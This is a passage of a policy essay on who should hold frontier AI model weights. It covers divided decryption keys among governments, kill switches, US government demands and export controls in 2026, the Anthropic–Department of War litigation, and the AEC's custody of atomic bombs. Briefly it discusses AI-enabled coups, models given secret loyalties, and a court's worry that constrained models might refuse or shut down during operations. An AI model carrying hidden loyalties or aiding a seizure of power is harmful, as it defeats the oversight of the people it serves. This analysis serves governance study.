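To require six of the nine shares, the dealer uses the curve f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ instead of a line, with five random coefficients. The nine governments receive f(1) to f(9). Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five points leave every possible key equally likely. The dealer also replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key. For a key of 256 bits, a common size, that prime would have 78 digits, and each share would be about 32 bytes.

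The governments could lose three shares and still recover the key, but if they lost four, nobody could decrypt the weights again. Requiring every share would be more fragile. The American government did this with the Clipper chip in the 1990s, splitting each key between two agencies, so losing either share meant losing the key. Shamir also shows how to replace the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new random curve with the same value at x = 0. A spy who stole three shares before the change and three after it could not combine them to recover the key.

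### Why one divides the key and not the weights

Dividing the key makes more sense than dividing the encrypted weights, though MacAskill writes that "parts" of the encrypted weights would go to the founders. In Shamir's scheme each share is as large as the secret, so nine shares of a two-terabyte model would take up 18 terabytes, and six governments would have to deliver 12 terabytes every time the project loaded the model. Cutting the file into nine pieces would save space, but the project would then need all nine, and any one government could destroy the model by losing its piece.

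It is easier to encrypt the file once, store copies wherever is convenient and divide only the short key. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a design for encrypted model files, assumes an attacker who already has the whole file. It also assumes a trustworthy system for storing keys and does not cover how to protect that system. In MacAskill's plan, the nine governments would have to provide it.

Dividing the key also allows the decryption rule to match the voting rule. Shamir points out that an important holder can receive more than one share. Suppose the United States received four shares and the other eight founders one each, and decryption required nine of the twelve. The United States would still need five partners, but the other founders together would be one share short, so the United States would have a technical veto to match its legal one. MacAskill does not propose this arrangement, and the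 other founders might object that the United States could lock them out of the model by refusing to take part or by losing its shares.

Whoever creates the key or operates the machine that recombines the shares could secretly keep a copy. Cryptographers have methods that never put the whole key in one place. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) describes one in which each holder applies its own share to the encrypted data and passes on only a partial result. Enough partial results together reveal the data. This protects the key, but the decrypted weights still end up on somebody's machine.

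### After decryption

The founders' vote controls whether anyone can decrypt the weights. Once a data centre has them in readable form, it can keep using them even if three founders withdraw their consent the next day.

This is a serious weakness in a project that puts half its computing in one country. The United States could have readable weights on its territory as soon as the project used the American data centres. American officials could enter the buildings, replace the staff and copy the weights. Secure enclaves would make this harder, but they protect least against a host that can work on the hardware in private. The companies that developed the models would be another risk, since their engineers need access to the weights throughout training.

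*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations where another party can verify that they are secure, including against insiders. It warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. MacAskill's project would make the weights harder to secure, because each data centre it built abroad for political balance would add a host that might copy them. The project could limit this risk by running its most capable model at only one or two sites, but it would then have to choose which governments to trust as hosts.

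The project could use permissions that expire unless six governments renew them each week. Any four governments could then stop the model by not signing, provided that the hardware resisted tampering by its host. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes hardware-enforced custody as a possible basis for verifiable commitments between countries about deployment and access, but treats this as a research goal. Expiring permissions would also make the project's customers depend on six governments signing on time every week.

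### What the kill switches add

Kill switches would stop machines that are already running, which the divided key cannot do. MacAskill does not specify whether one government could use them alone, but the natural reading seems to be that it could. If so, a government that discovered an American takeover could shut down the data centres without waiting for five others to agree.

The switches would work well against a slow or partial breach of the rules, such as a contractor running a model for an unapproved purpose. They are less convincing against the takeover MacAskill has in mind, because a host that planned to seize a data centre could first disconnect the switch or copy the weights to machines without one. To be useful against a takeover, the switch would have to survive tampering by the people who controlled the building, and the other governments would have to notice the takeover before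 the host finished copying the weights.

MacAskill concedes in the newsletter edition that the United States might not accept shared kill switches. He offers a variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, where each founder would own a fraction of the project's chips and could destroy only its own. This seems more credible for chips on the owner's territory, because the owner would not depend on a foreign host to leave the mechanism alone. But if the other founders destroyed every chip outside the United States, they would lose their own investments and the American half would still be running.

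It is hard for the plan to both attract the United States and protect everyone else. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join otherwise, and he argues that other countries could persuade it to join partly because it would control most decisions. Safeguards strong enough to stop an American takeover would remove some of that control. He has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will produce AI that does what its developers intend.

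### Could a member train a rival?

A founder that lost a vote could try to train its own model. In the main plan, members agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty is more permissive. It lets a member use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model if the project approves the run and can check that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research.

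The United States would have the staff and the chips to break this promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁷ in just under four months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that American AI clusters had the computing power of about 1.08 million H100s in October 2025, while the other G7 members had the equivalent of 79,000 between them. The smaller founders would therefore find it much harder than the United States to train a rival.

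Other members would probably notice an American run of that size, since very large data centres are hard to hide. Their best way to stop it might be to restrict the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that no other company can currently replace, and MacAskill lists withholding such equipment among the threats that could bring the United States into the project. The same threat could help keep it there, but withholding the machines would take effect slowly, because chips already in American data centres would keep working for years.

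In Intelsat's day the United States had this kind of leverage over its allies. France and Germany designed their Symphonie satellites partly to compete with Intelsat, but they had no European rocket to launch them. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the launch contract with NASA allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses. NASA launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975, and they never became a commercial rival to Intelsat.

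### Breaking a deadlock

MacAskill includes no procedure for resolving a deadlock over decryption. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto could "paralyze" a group, and he recommended choosing the group's size and voting threshold so that a large majority can act and a large minority can block. If decryption requires six of the nine governments, four could block it, even in an emergency such as a cyberattack that the project's model could help to repel.

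A deadlock would also affect governments unequally. If the weights were encrypted, nobody could use them until the dispute ended. If the model was already running, it would keep running, and delay would favour the governments content with how the hosts were using it.

Intelsat had a procedure for breaking deadlocks. Forethought explains that for some important decisions, including budgets and launches, the votes needed in addition to the American share fell from 12.5% to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever.

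This rule is hard to reproduce with a divided key. The project might want five governments to be enough after 60 days, but Shamir's scheme fixes the threshold when the dealer creates the shares. If the dealer gave out a second set that needed only five holders, five governments could use it on the first day. Someone would have to hold back the second set until the 60 days had passed, and all nine governments would have to trust this additional custodian.

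In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body may change certain limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. MacAskill's project could similarly let a smaller group authorise decryption for 30 days. However, a host that copied the weights during that time would still have them after the authorisation expired.

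### Other international designs

The two other international designs mentioned above do not divide the weights or their key among governments. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose a partnership of middle-sized AI powers that would exclude the United States and China. They let the founders decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or release them openly, and assume licensing only for illustration. Open release would make any later custody of those models pointless.

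Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to rely as little as possible on computing that is foreign-owned or located in non-member countries, because a provider could tamper with models or cut off access. They acknowledge that better hardware security could change this assessment. Leaving out the United States removes the country that MacAskill's safeguards are mainly meant to restrain, but it also gives up most of the world's AI computing. Members would still have to trust whichever of them hosted the largest data centres.

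The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt the development of more capable models, so it puts its strictest controls on chips and training. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's treaty, and puts large groups of chips under inspection. The United States and China would initially form the governing council, each with a veto. The council might be able to disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing.

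Developers would keep their weights under this agreement. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the technical body could demand saved versions of the model, including the final one, and test them. It would hold a copy for inspection but could not withhold the model from its owner. Other governments could not use the model unless the owner agreed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on training come too late for a model that is already dangerous to run, and that such a model would require more invasive controls on its use.

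## Handing weights to the United States government

A single government could take custody of weights without the negotiation that nine governments would need. A bill before the US Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would let the Department of Energy demand the weights of very large AI models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025.

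### What the 2025 bill would require

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give the department, "on request", whatever materials the programme needs. The bill lists the model's code, training data and weights among the possible materials. Developers would therefore have to hand over weights only if the Secretary of Energy asked for them.

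The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. The bill sets no deadline for a developer to deliver its weights. A company counts as a developer under the bill once it takes steps to start a training run, so the secretary could presumably ask for a model that was still in training. A developer that failed to comply could not give anyone outside the company access to its model, whether by selling access or by publishing the weights. It would also face a fine of at least $1 million a day, though the ban on deployment would probably hurt a large laboratory more.

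The department would report on each model's risks and recommend ways to contain them, but a developer that had cooperated could release a model even if it did badly on the tests. The bill leaves stricter rules to Congress. The secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days of enactment.

The programme would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and might modify itself to escape human control. The bill lists "potential nationalization" among these options. The department would have to study public ownership, but the bill gives it no power to take over a company or a model.

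In the terms used for the earlier cases, the bill provides access for testing. The department would have a deposit copy if it kept the file, and the bill does not require it to return or delete the file, even when the programme expires after seven years. The bill also does not regulate how the department stores weights or who else in the government may use them. Developers would keep and go on using their own copies, so the arrangement falls well short of exclusive custody. Unlike ordinary escrow, the bill sets no release condition, so the department could run the model as soon as it arrived.

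The secretary could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

As of June 2026, the bill-tracking site LegisLetter listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

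### Controlling release without holding weights

During 2026 the Trump administration gained considerable control over new models without taking custody of any weights. Its formal policy, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, is voluntary. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify for early government access. The government and the developer then jointly choose which "trusted partners" get early access.

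The order calls for protections against leaks while the government has access, including measures against insiders. But under another clause, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer whose model leaked from a federal agency would need another legal ground to sue.

The administration had considered going further. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested vetting new models the way the government vets drugs. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a model, which the final version cut to 30. The article criticises the final order because a voluntary scheme cannot bind a reckless developer, or one that cooperates now and changes its mind later.

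Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bind a developer. Its letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. They were covered because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

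Commerce's letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), published before the letter became public, had suggested that Commerce used a power connected with weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but Just Security found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner.

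Cooperating with the government beforehand did not protect Anthropic from export controls. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release on 9 June. In late June, Commerce allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

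OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on 26 June, though it had received no formal order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the restriction. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from both companies. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

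The administration finished the detailed framework under the June order in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. By October, Conner was calling the practice "de facto" licensing, and it was still unclear which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

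Only one of these measures clearly bound a developer:

| Measure | Legal force on developers | Does the government receive weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill of 2025 | None unless Congress passes it | Yes, on request |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | None; it directs federal agencies | It provides only for "access" |
| Commerce letter of 12 June | Binding on Anthropic until Commerce withdrew it | No |
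| Request to OpenAI in June | None | No |
| Framework of August | Voluntary, according to the White House | Unknown while the text is secret |

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, so it left the Commerce Department's existing powers under export law intact. The use of those powers is hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary procedure for suing federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

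The power to change the conditions also rests with very few people. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require such a review. One cabinet member could therefore stop the sale of a frontier model and allow it again 18 days later.

An order of this kind is cheaper than custody, but it gives the government no ability to run the model itself.

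### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, had a different complaint in early 2026. It could already run Anthropic's models on its own systems, but it wanted to use them without the company's restrictions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute.

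The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the department or its contractors, the company could not read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but this was only a contract term, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

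In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to meet defence needs. Accounts of the second threat differ. The court's order describes a plan to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the department would use the software even if the company objected.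 Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the department would force Anthropic to tailor the model to the military's needs.

The department could have ignored the usage policy with the copy it already had, but it would probably have needed Anthropic's engineers to change how the model behaved, since some of Claude's restraint is trained into the weights. The court also noted that Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. A government that seized the weights would still depend on the developer for the next version.

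Anthropic refused, and the department did not invoke the act. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Department of War up to six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He also designated it a supply chain risk under two laws that let the department exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage.

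The department justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It backed away from this claim in court after Anthropic produced evidence that it lacked the access to do this. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused the statute. She also accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

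On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law. The judges ruled two to one that it was reasonable to treat Anthropic's restrictions as a risk. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. That concern could apply even if Anthropic cannot reach the deployed copy, because a model can refuse a task on its own. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

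Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's position, arguing that a supplier of essential military AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Congress may take the other side. The LessWrong post *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill contained language to stop the department from designating domestic companies as risks for declining contract terms.

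The dispute is good evidence of how hard a government may press a developer, but weaker evidence of what the law allows, because no court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could compel Anthropic. Judge Lin mentioned the threat to use the Act only to show that the department's position was inconsistent, since it had proposed to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger.

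### Could the government compel custody?

A president would need legal authority to take the weights. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he could not do so without authorisation from Congress, which had rejected a similar power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote separately that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has done neither.

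An order to surrender weights would probably fall into Jackson's uncertain category. Congress has left the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in committee, which is weaker evidence of opposition than voting the power down. The government would therefore look for an existing statute to authorize the order.

The Defense Production Act originally allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The president can still require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could plausibly use these powers to order a service that a laboratory already sells. Ordering the laboratory to train a model without its usual safeguards would be a larger step, and taking away its own copy of the weights would be larger still.

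Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order if it does not supply what is ordered, or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. But the executive branch could amend the regulations.

Even with clear authority from Congress, the government might have to pay for the weights. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected to a law that let the agency use and disclose the data. The Court held that doing so could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data as trade secrets between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed their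 confidentiality. After 1978, the law stated in advance how the agency could use companies' data, so Monsanto had no takings claim over data it then submitted voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell its pesticides.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill resembles the law after 1978 because it would make handing over weights a condition of deployment. But the bill would also require materials from developers that had trained a model without releasing it, and they would get nothing in exchange. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers required to give up part of their crop, the Supreme Court also narrowed the Monsanto reasoning. It held that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property, and it contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. To rely on Monsanto, the government would have to persuade judges that a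 frontier model is more like a dangerous pesticide than like raisins.

The government could more easily defend taking a confidential copy for testing than taking exclusive custody. The developer would keep its model and its trade secret, so its loss might be small unless the government leaked the file or used it to compete. Exclusive custody would deprive the developer of its product, and compensation could run to many billions of dollars. A developer might still be unable to prevent the transfer, even though compensation would not undo the copying. In the Monsanto case, the Court held that a company with a right to compensation should seek it afterwards.

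The First Amendment's limits on government demands for weights are less settled. American courts have treated computer source code as speech in some cases because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. Weights are harder to classify because people cannot read them to learn someone's ideas. Even if weights are speech, demanding a confidential copy would restrict little expression. Forcing a company to retrain a model to give different answers looks more like compelled speech, and banning the publication of weights would raise the question of whether the ban restricts speech. Judge Lin's decision mostly avoids this uncertainty because it concerns Anthropic's public statements. Under her reasoning, an otherwise lawful demand for weights could be unconstitutional if the government made it to punish a critic.

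### Is the government a safe custodian?

Supporters of a government custodian can point to the government's experience of guarding secrets with classified networks, armed guards and vetted staff. A private laboratory would struggle to match all of this when defending against a foreign intelligence service. But the government has also lost secrets that were as easy to copy as weights. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Since a second copy of the weights would give thieves another target, helping laboratories guard the copies they already have seems a better use of the government's expertise.

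The argument from legitimacy is stronger. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a laboratory. Hegseth made this argument when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the armed forces operate, and Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the department. Philip Zelikow and colleagues argue in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) that governments need their own ability to assess the worst dangers of AI and should not depend on companies for it. That supports access for testing but does not by itself justify keeping the weights, since evaluators can run a model inside a secure enclave without holding a copy.

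Opponents reply that an election does not make every official decision legitimate. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that under secret rules the administration could give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. It also accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and proposes that Congress provide for disclosure, judicial review and possibly a vote to overrule the president. A supporter of custody could back a statute with all these conditions, so the objection to secrecy applies more to the government's practice in 2026 than to custody in general.

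The most serious disagreement concerns the seizure of power. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought notes that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, but that advanced AI could do their work. Forethought worries about exclusive access to the best models, systems built to obey one leader, and systems given secret loyalties by their makers. A government that could examine a laboratory's weights might discover a secret loyalty, or at least deter executives from planting one.

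Officials could also use the same weights to train a system loyal to them. Heads of state and military officers already command armed forces, so they would need less help from AI to seize power than a company executive would. Anthropic's two restrictions concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would both be useful in a coup. The department could reply that it asked only for lawful uses, which is a fair answer while courts and Congress can enforce the law, but a coup is an attempt to escape that enforcement. Once officials hold a copy that the developer cannot monitor or shut down, the developer's conditions offer little protection.

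This makes a deposit copy less dangerous than exclusive custody in one respect. If the laboratory and the government can both run the model, each can use it to watch for and resist abuse by the other, whereas nobody outside the government can do so if it has the only usable copy. But each additional copy creates another group of insiders. MacAskill's proposal to divide a key among nine governments addresses the danger of one state acting alone. A domestic version could require Congress or a court to approve certain uses, though this would restrain officials only if they could not run the weights without that approval.

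Another alternative is to spread ownership while leaving the weights with companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), proposes that companies develop AGI with investors from many countries, under rules that governments set. His plan depends on reducing the risk of expropriation, because foreign shareholders would gain little from a company whose main asset the host government could seize. Compulsory government custody would increase that risk. But shareholders could not stop executives who already had the weights from misusing them, so the plan still needs internal controls and a government willing to enforce the rules.

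The custodian can also change after Congress has chosen one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of the atomic bomb, but the armed forces gradually took over custody during the next two decades. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would likewise give custody to a civilian department, though one that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Nothing in the bill stops the Secretary of Energy from passing a model's weights to the Department of War or the NSA.

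## Civilian custody of the atomic bomb, 1946 to 1950

The law that first gave civilians custody of the atomic bomb also let the president return it to the armed forces. From January 1947 until mid-1950, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held every American atomic bomb, apart from short loans to the services for training. The services would have to drop the bombs in a war but could not keep any. The AEC's custody was exclusive because no usable bomb existed outside its control. The AEC was an unusual custodian because its own laboratories designed the weapons. Its custody restrained the intended user, the armed forces, whereas exclusive custody of model weights would restrain the developer.

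### How Congress chose a civilian custodian

The US Army, which had run the Manhattan Project to build the first bombs, helped draft the first bill on who should control atomic energy in peacetime. In October 1945, President Truman urged Congress to pass the bill, known as May–Johnson after its sponsors, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) says the bill would have let serving officers join a part-time governing board and fill the two full-time posts beneath it.

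Many of the project's scientists opposed the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that they had tolerated military control of research during the war but thought it unacceptable afterwards. They also objected to the penalties for security breaches, ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

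Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945 that provided for full-time commissioners and civilian custody of the weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, objected to both. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on 1 June 1946. The House wanted one military member on the commission, but Time magazine reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, refused and the House gave way. Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August. The act was only a partial victory for the scientists, because it allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

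Vandenberg had also won the services a concession, an amendment creating a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy departments. He did not want the committee to find "a single closed door" at the AEC. The AEC had to keep the committee fully informed and consult it on everything the committee considered military, including the storage of bombs. If the committee thought the AEC was interfering with the services' responsibilities, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either secretary could take the matter to the president for a final decision. The act also required the head of the AEC's weapons division to be a member of the armed forces. Over the next two years, the services used their rights to information and appeal to try to regain custody of the bombs.

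### The president's power to deliver bombs

Under section 6 of the act, the president could direct the Commission to hand weapons over to the armed services for any use he thought national defence required. He could also authorise the services to make atomic weapons themselves.

This clause left the release condition to the president's judgement alone. Congress had chosen the custodian by statute, but the president could move the bombs elsewhere without a new law or a declared emergency, and the AEC could object but not refuse. The act set no limit on how many bombs he could deliver or how long the services could keep them. In April 1950 the Defense Department's general counsel advised that the president could order the transfer of whole bombs or parts of them, and that no law prevented the department from receiving them.

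The armed services could not bypass the AEC without the president's help. The act made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. This control over production made its custody secure, because the army could not build replacement bombs. An AI laboratory shut out of its own weights, by contrast, might retrain the model.

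### What the AEC held in 1947

Truman ordered the transfer of the Manhattan Project's property to the AEC at the end of 1946. The AEC soon found that it had very little to guard. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes how the five commissioners gave Truman a short report on 3 April 1947. The report left the number of available bombs blank, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman the figure aloud. Truman was visibly shocked. None of the bombs was assembled, the civilian assembly teams had broken up, and the military teams had not finished their training.

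The Department of Defense gives the figure as about 13. According to a government history in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, the AEC probably had enough parts for only seven. The two figures may measure different things. Some essential components were scarce, so the AEC could have had nuclear material for more bombs than it could complete. At a second meeting that month, Truman approved a production plan and asked Lilienthal to keep the document, with its numbers written in by hand, because it was too sensitive for White House files.

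Atomic bombs could not be used immediately in early 1947, whoever had custody. Each was nearly the size of a small aircraft. Its case held electronics, precision instruments and shaped high explosives around a core of plutonium or uranium, and assembling it took a skilled team. These teams were still so scarce in April 1948 that one commissioner, Lewis Strauss, warned against sending them all to the Pacific for weapon tests. He feared that a surprise attack on the test fleet could destroy the country's ability to assemble its bombs.

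### Six duties of a custodian

In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, formally asked the AEC to give the services custody of completed weapons. The AEC took months to study the question. The following May the committee and four of the five commissioners travelled to New Mexico, where the AEC designed, assembled and stored its bombs, to discuss it on the spot. During the talks the committee defined custody as six responsibilities:

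1. accounting for weapons and their components, nuclear and non-nuclear;
2. protecting them physically in storage;
3. inspecting them, both routinely and for operational purposes;
4. repairing components where necessary, if the custodian was able to;
5. making weapons available for training combat personnel;
6. making weapons available to scientists, who could study them and improve their design or storage.

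The list describes the work of a careful storekeeper and includes no authority to use a bomb. That helped the committee's case, because soldiers could learn to do most of the work. Donald Carpenter, a Remington Arms executive who had replaced Brereton as chairman, thought they already had. The exception was studying stored weapons to find improvements, and he proposed giving AEC scientists access to the stockpile for that.

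Carpenter's compromise made sense if the dispute was about competence. The AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, mostly thought the services could learn the technical work in time, and they suggested transferring part of the stockpile. But the commissioners also objected on principle and refused to join Carpenter in recommending a transfer.

### The military's case

General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves as head of the services' joint atomic weapons organisation, wrote the fullest statement of the military's case. He began with unity of command, arguing that both orders and control over weapons should run in a single line from the president to the units that would fight. If two organisations shared a function, he argued, each might fail to act, even without negligence, because neither fully understood what it was supposed to do. War planners also had to know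 exactly where every bomb was and what condition it was in, and they believed they could not depend on another agency for this.

Nichols's second argument was that crews needed the same confidence in the atomic bomb that soldiers gain in a rifle by cleaning and firing it many times. He argued that they could get it only by handling, assembling and repairing the actual weapons, and that they also had to know how far they could alter or repair a bomb without making it less effective.

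The third argument was speed, and the crisis over Berlin made it more urgent. The Soviet Union cut the city's last land link with western Germany on 24 June 1948, and Truman responded by sending B-29 bombers to Britain and Germany, though the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, told Truman in July that divided control could lead to confusion during a surprise attack. In his request, he also argued that the services could spread the bombs out so that they would be ready for prompt delivery, and that the services' experience with the weapons would help scientists design better ones (Wellerstein, 2025).

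The AEC found speed the hardest argument to answer for foreign bases. Lilienthal conceded in June that the AEC could not keep custody of bombs stationed overseas. If the president decided to store complete weapons near the bombers, he would have to give the armed services custody of them.

### The AEC's case

Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied the technical arguments for civilian custody. In late 1947 he wrote that the bombs in the stockpile were closer to laboratory devices than to factory products, so assembling and testing them still took scientists with instruments and could not be left to a technician with a checklist. He made a stronger argument the following May, when tests in the Pacific had just made almost every component of the existing bombs obsolete. If the services had custody, the AEC could not simply send them new parts, because many weapons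 would have to come back to its own workshops for rebuilding. Routine inspection of stored bombs also showed scientists what to improve, so Bradbury thought that the weapons' developers should inspect them. An AI laboratory could make the same case today against an outside custodian of its model weights.

The AEC also denied that civilian custody would cause delay. Bradbury argued that quick delivery depended on good procedures, not on whether the custodians were in the military. After visiting the storage and assembly base at Sandia, near Albuquerque, in April 1948, the AEC's general manager reported that an emergency transfer would not be delayed. Lilienthal told Forrestal in June that a message from the president would take at most thirty minutes to reach Sandia. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, seemed unaware of these procedures. The AEC's answer was persuasive for storage sites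 in the United States, although delivering a bomb would take longer than delivering the message.

The argument that civilians should keep custody because they had the technical skill was bound to weaken, because the AEC was helping to train soldiers in the same work. Admiral William Parsons, who sat on the Military Liaison Committee, said it was time to drop the idea that only an Einstein could assemble or test an atomic bomb.

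Lilienthal relied more on the argument for civilian control. He held that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because any decision about it would have wide diplomatic consequences, and that Congress had created the AEC for this reason. However, the Department of Defense's history fairly points out that since 1947 the services had answered to a civilian secretary of defense, who could not have been an active officer in a regular force within the previous ten years. In that sense, military custody would still have been under civilian control. But it would have left the bombs with an organisation that was planning to use them, which Lilienthal wanted to prevent.

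### Fifteen minutes at the White House

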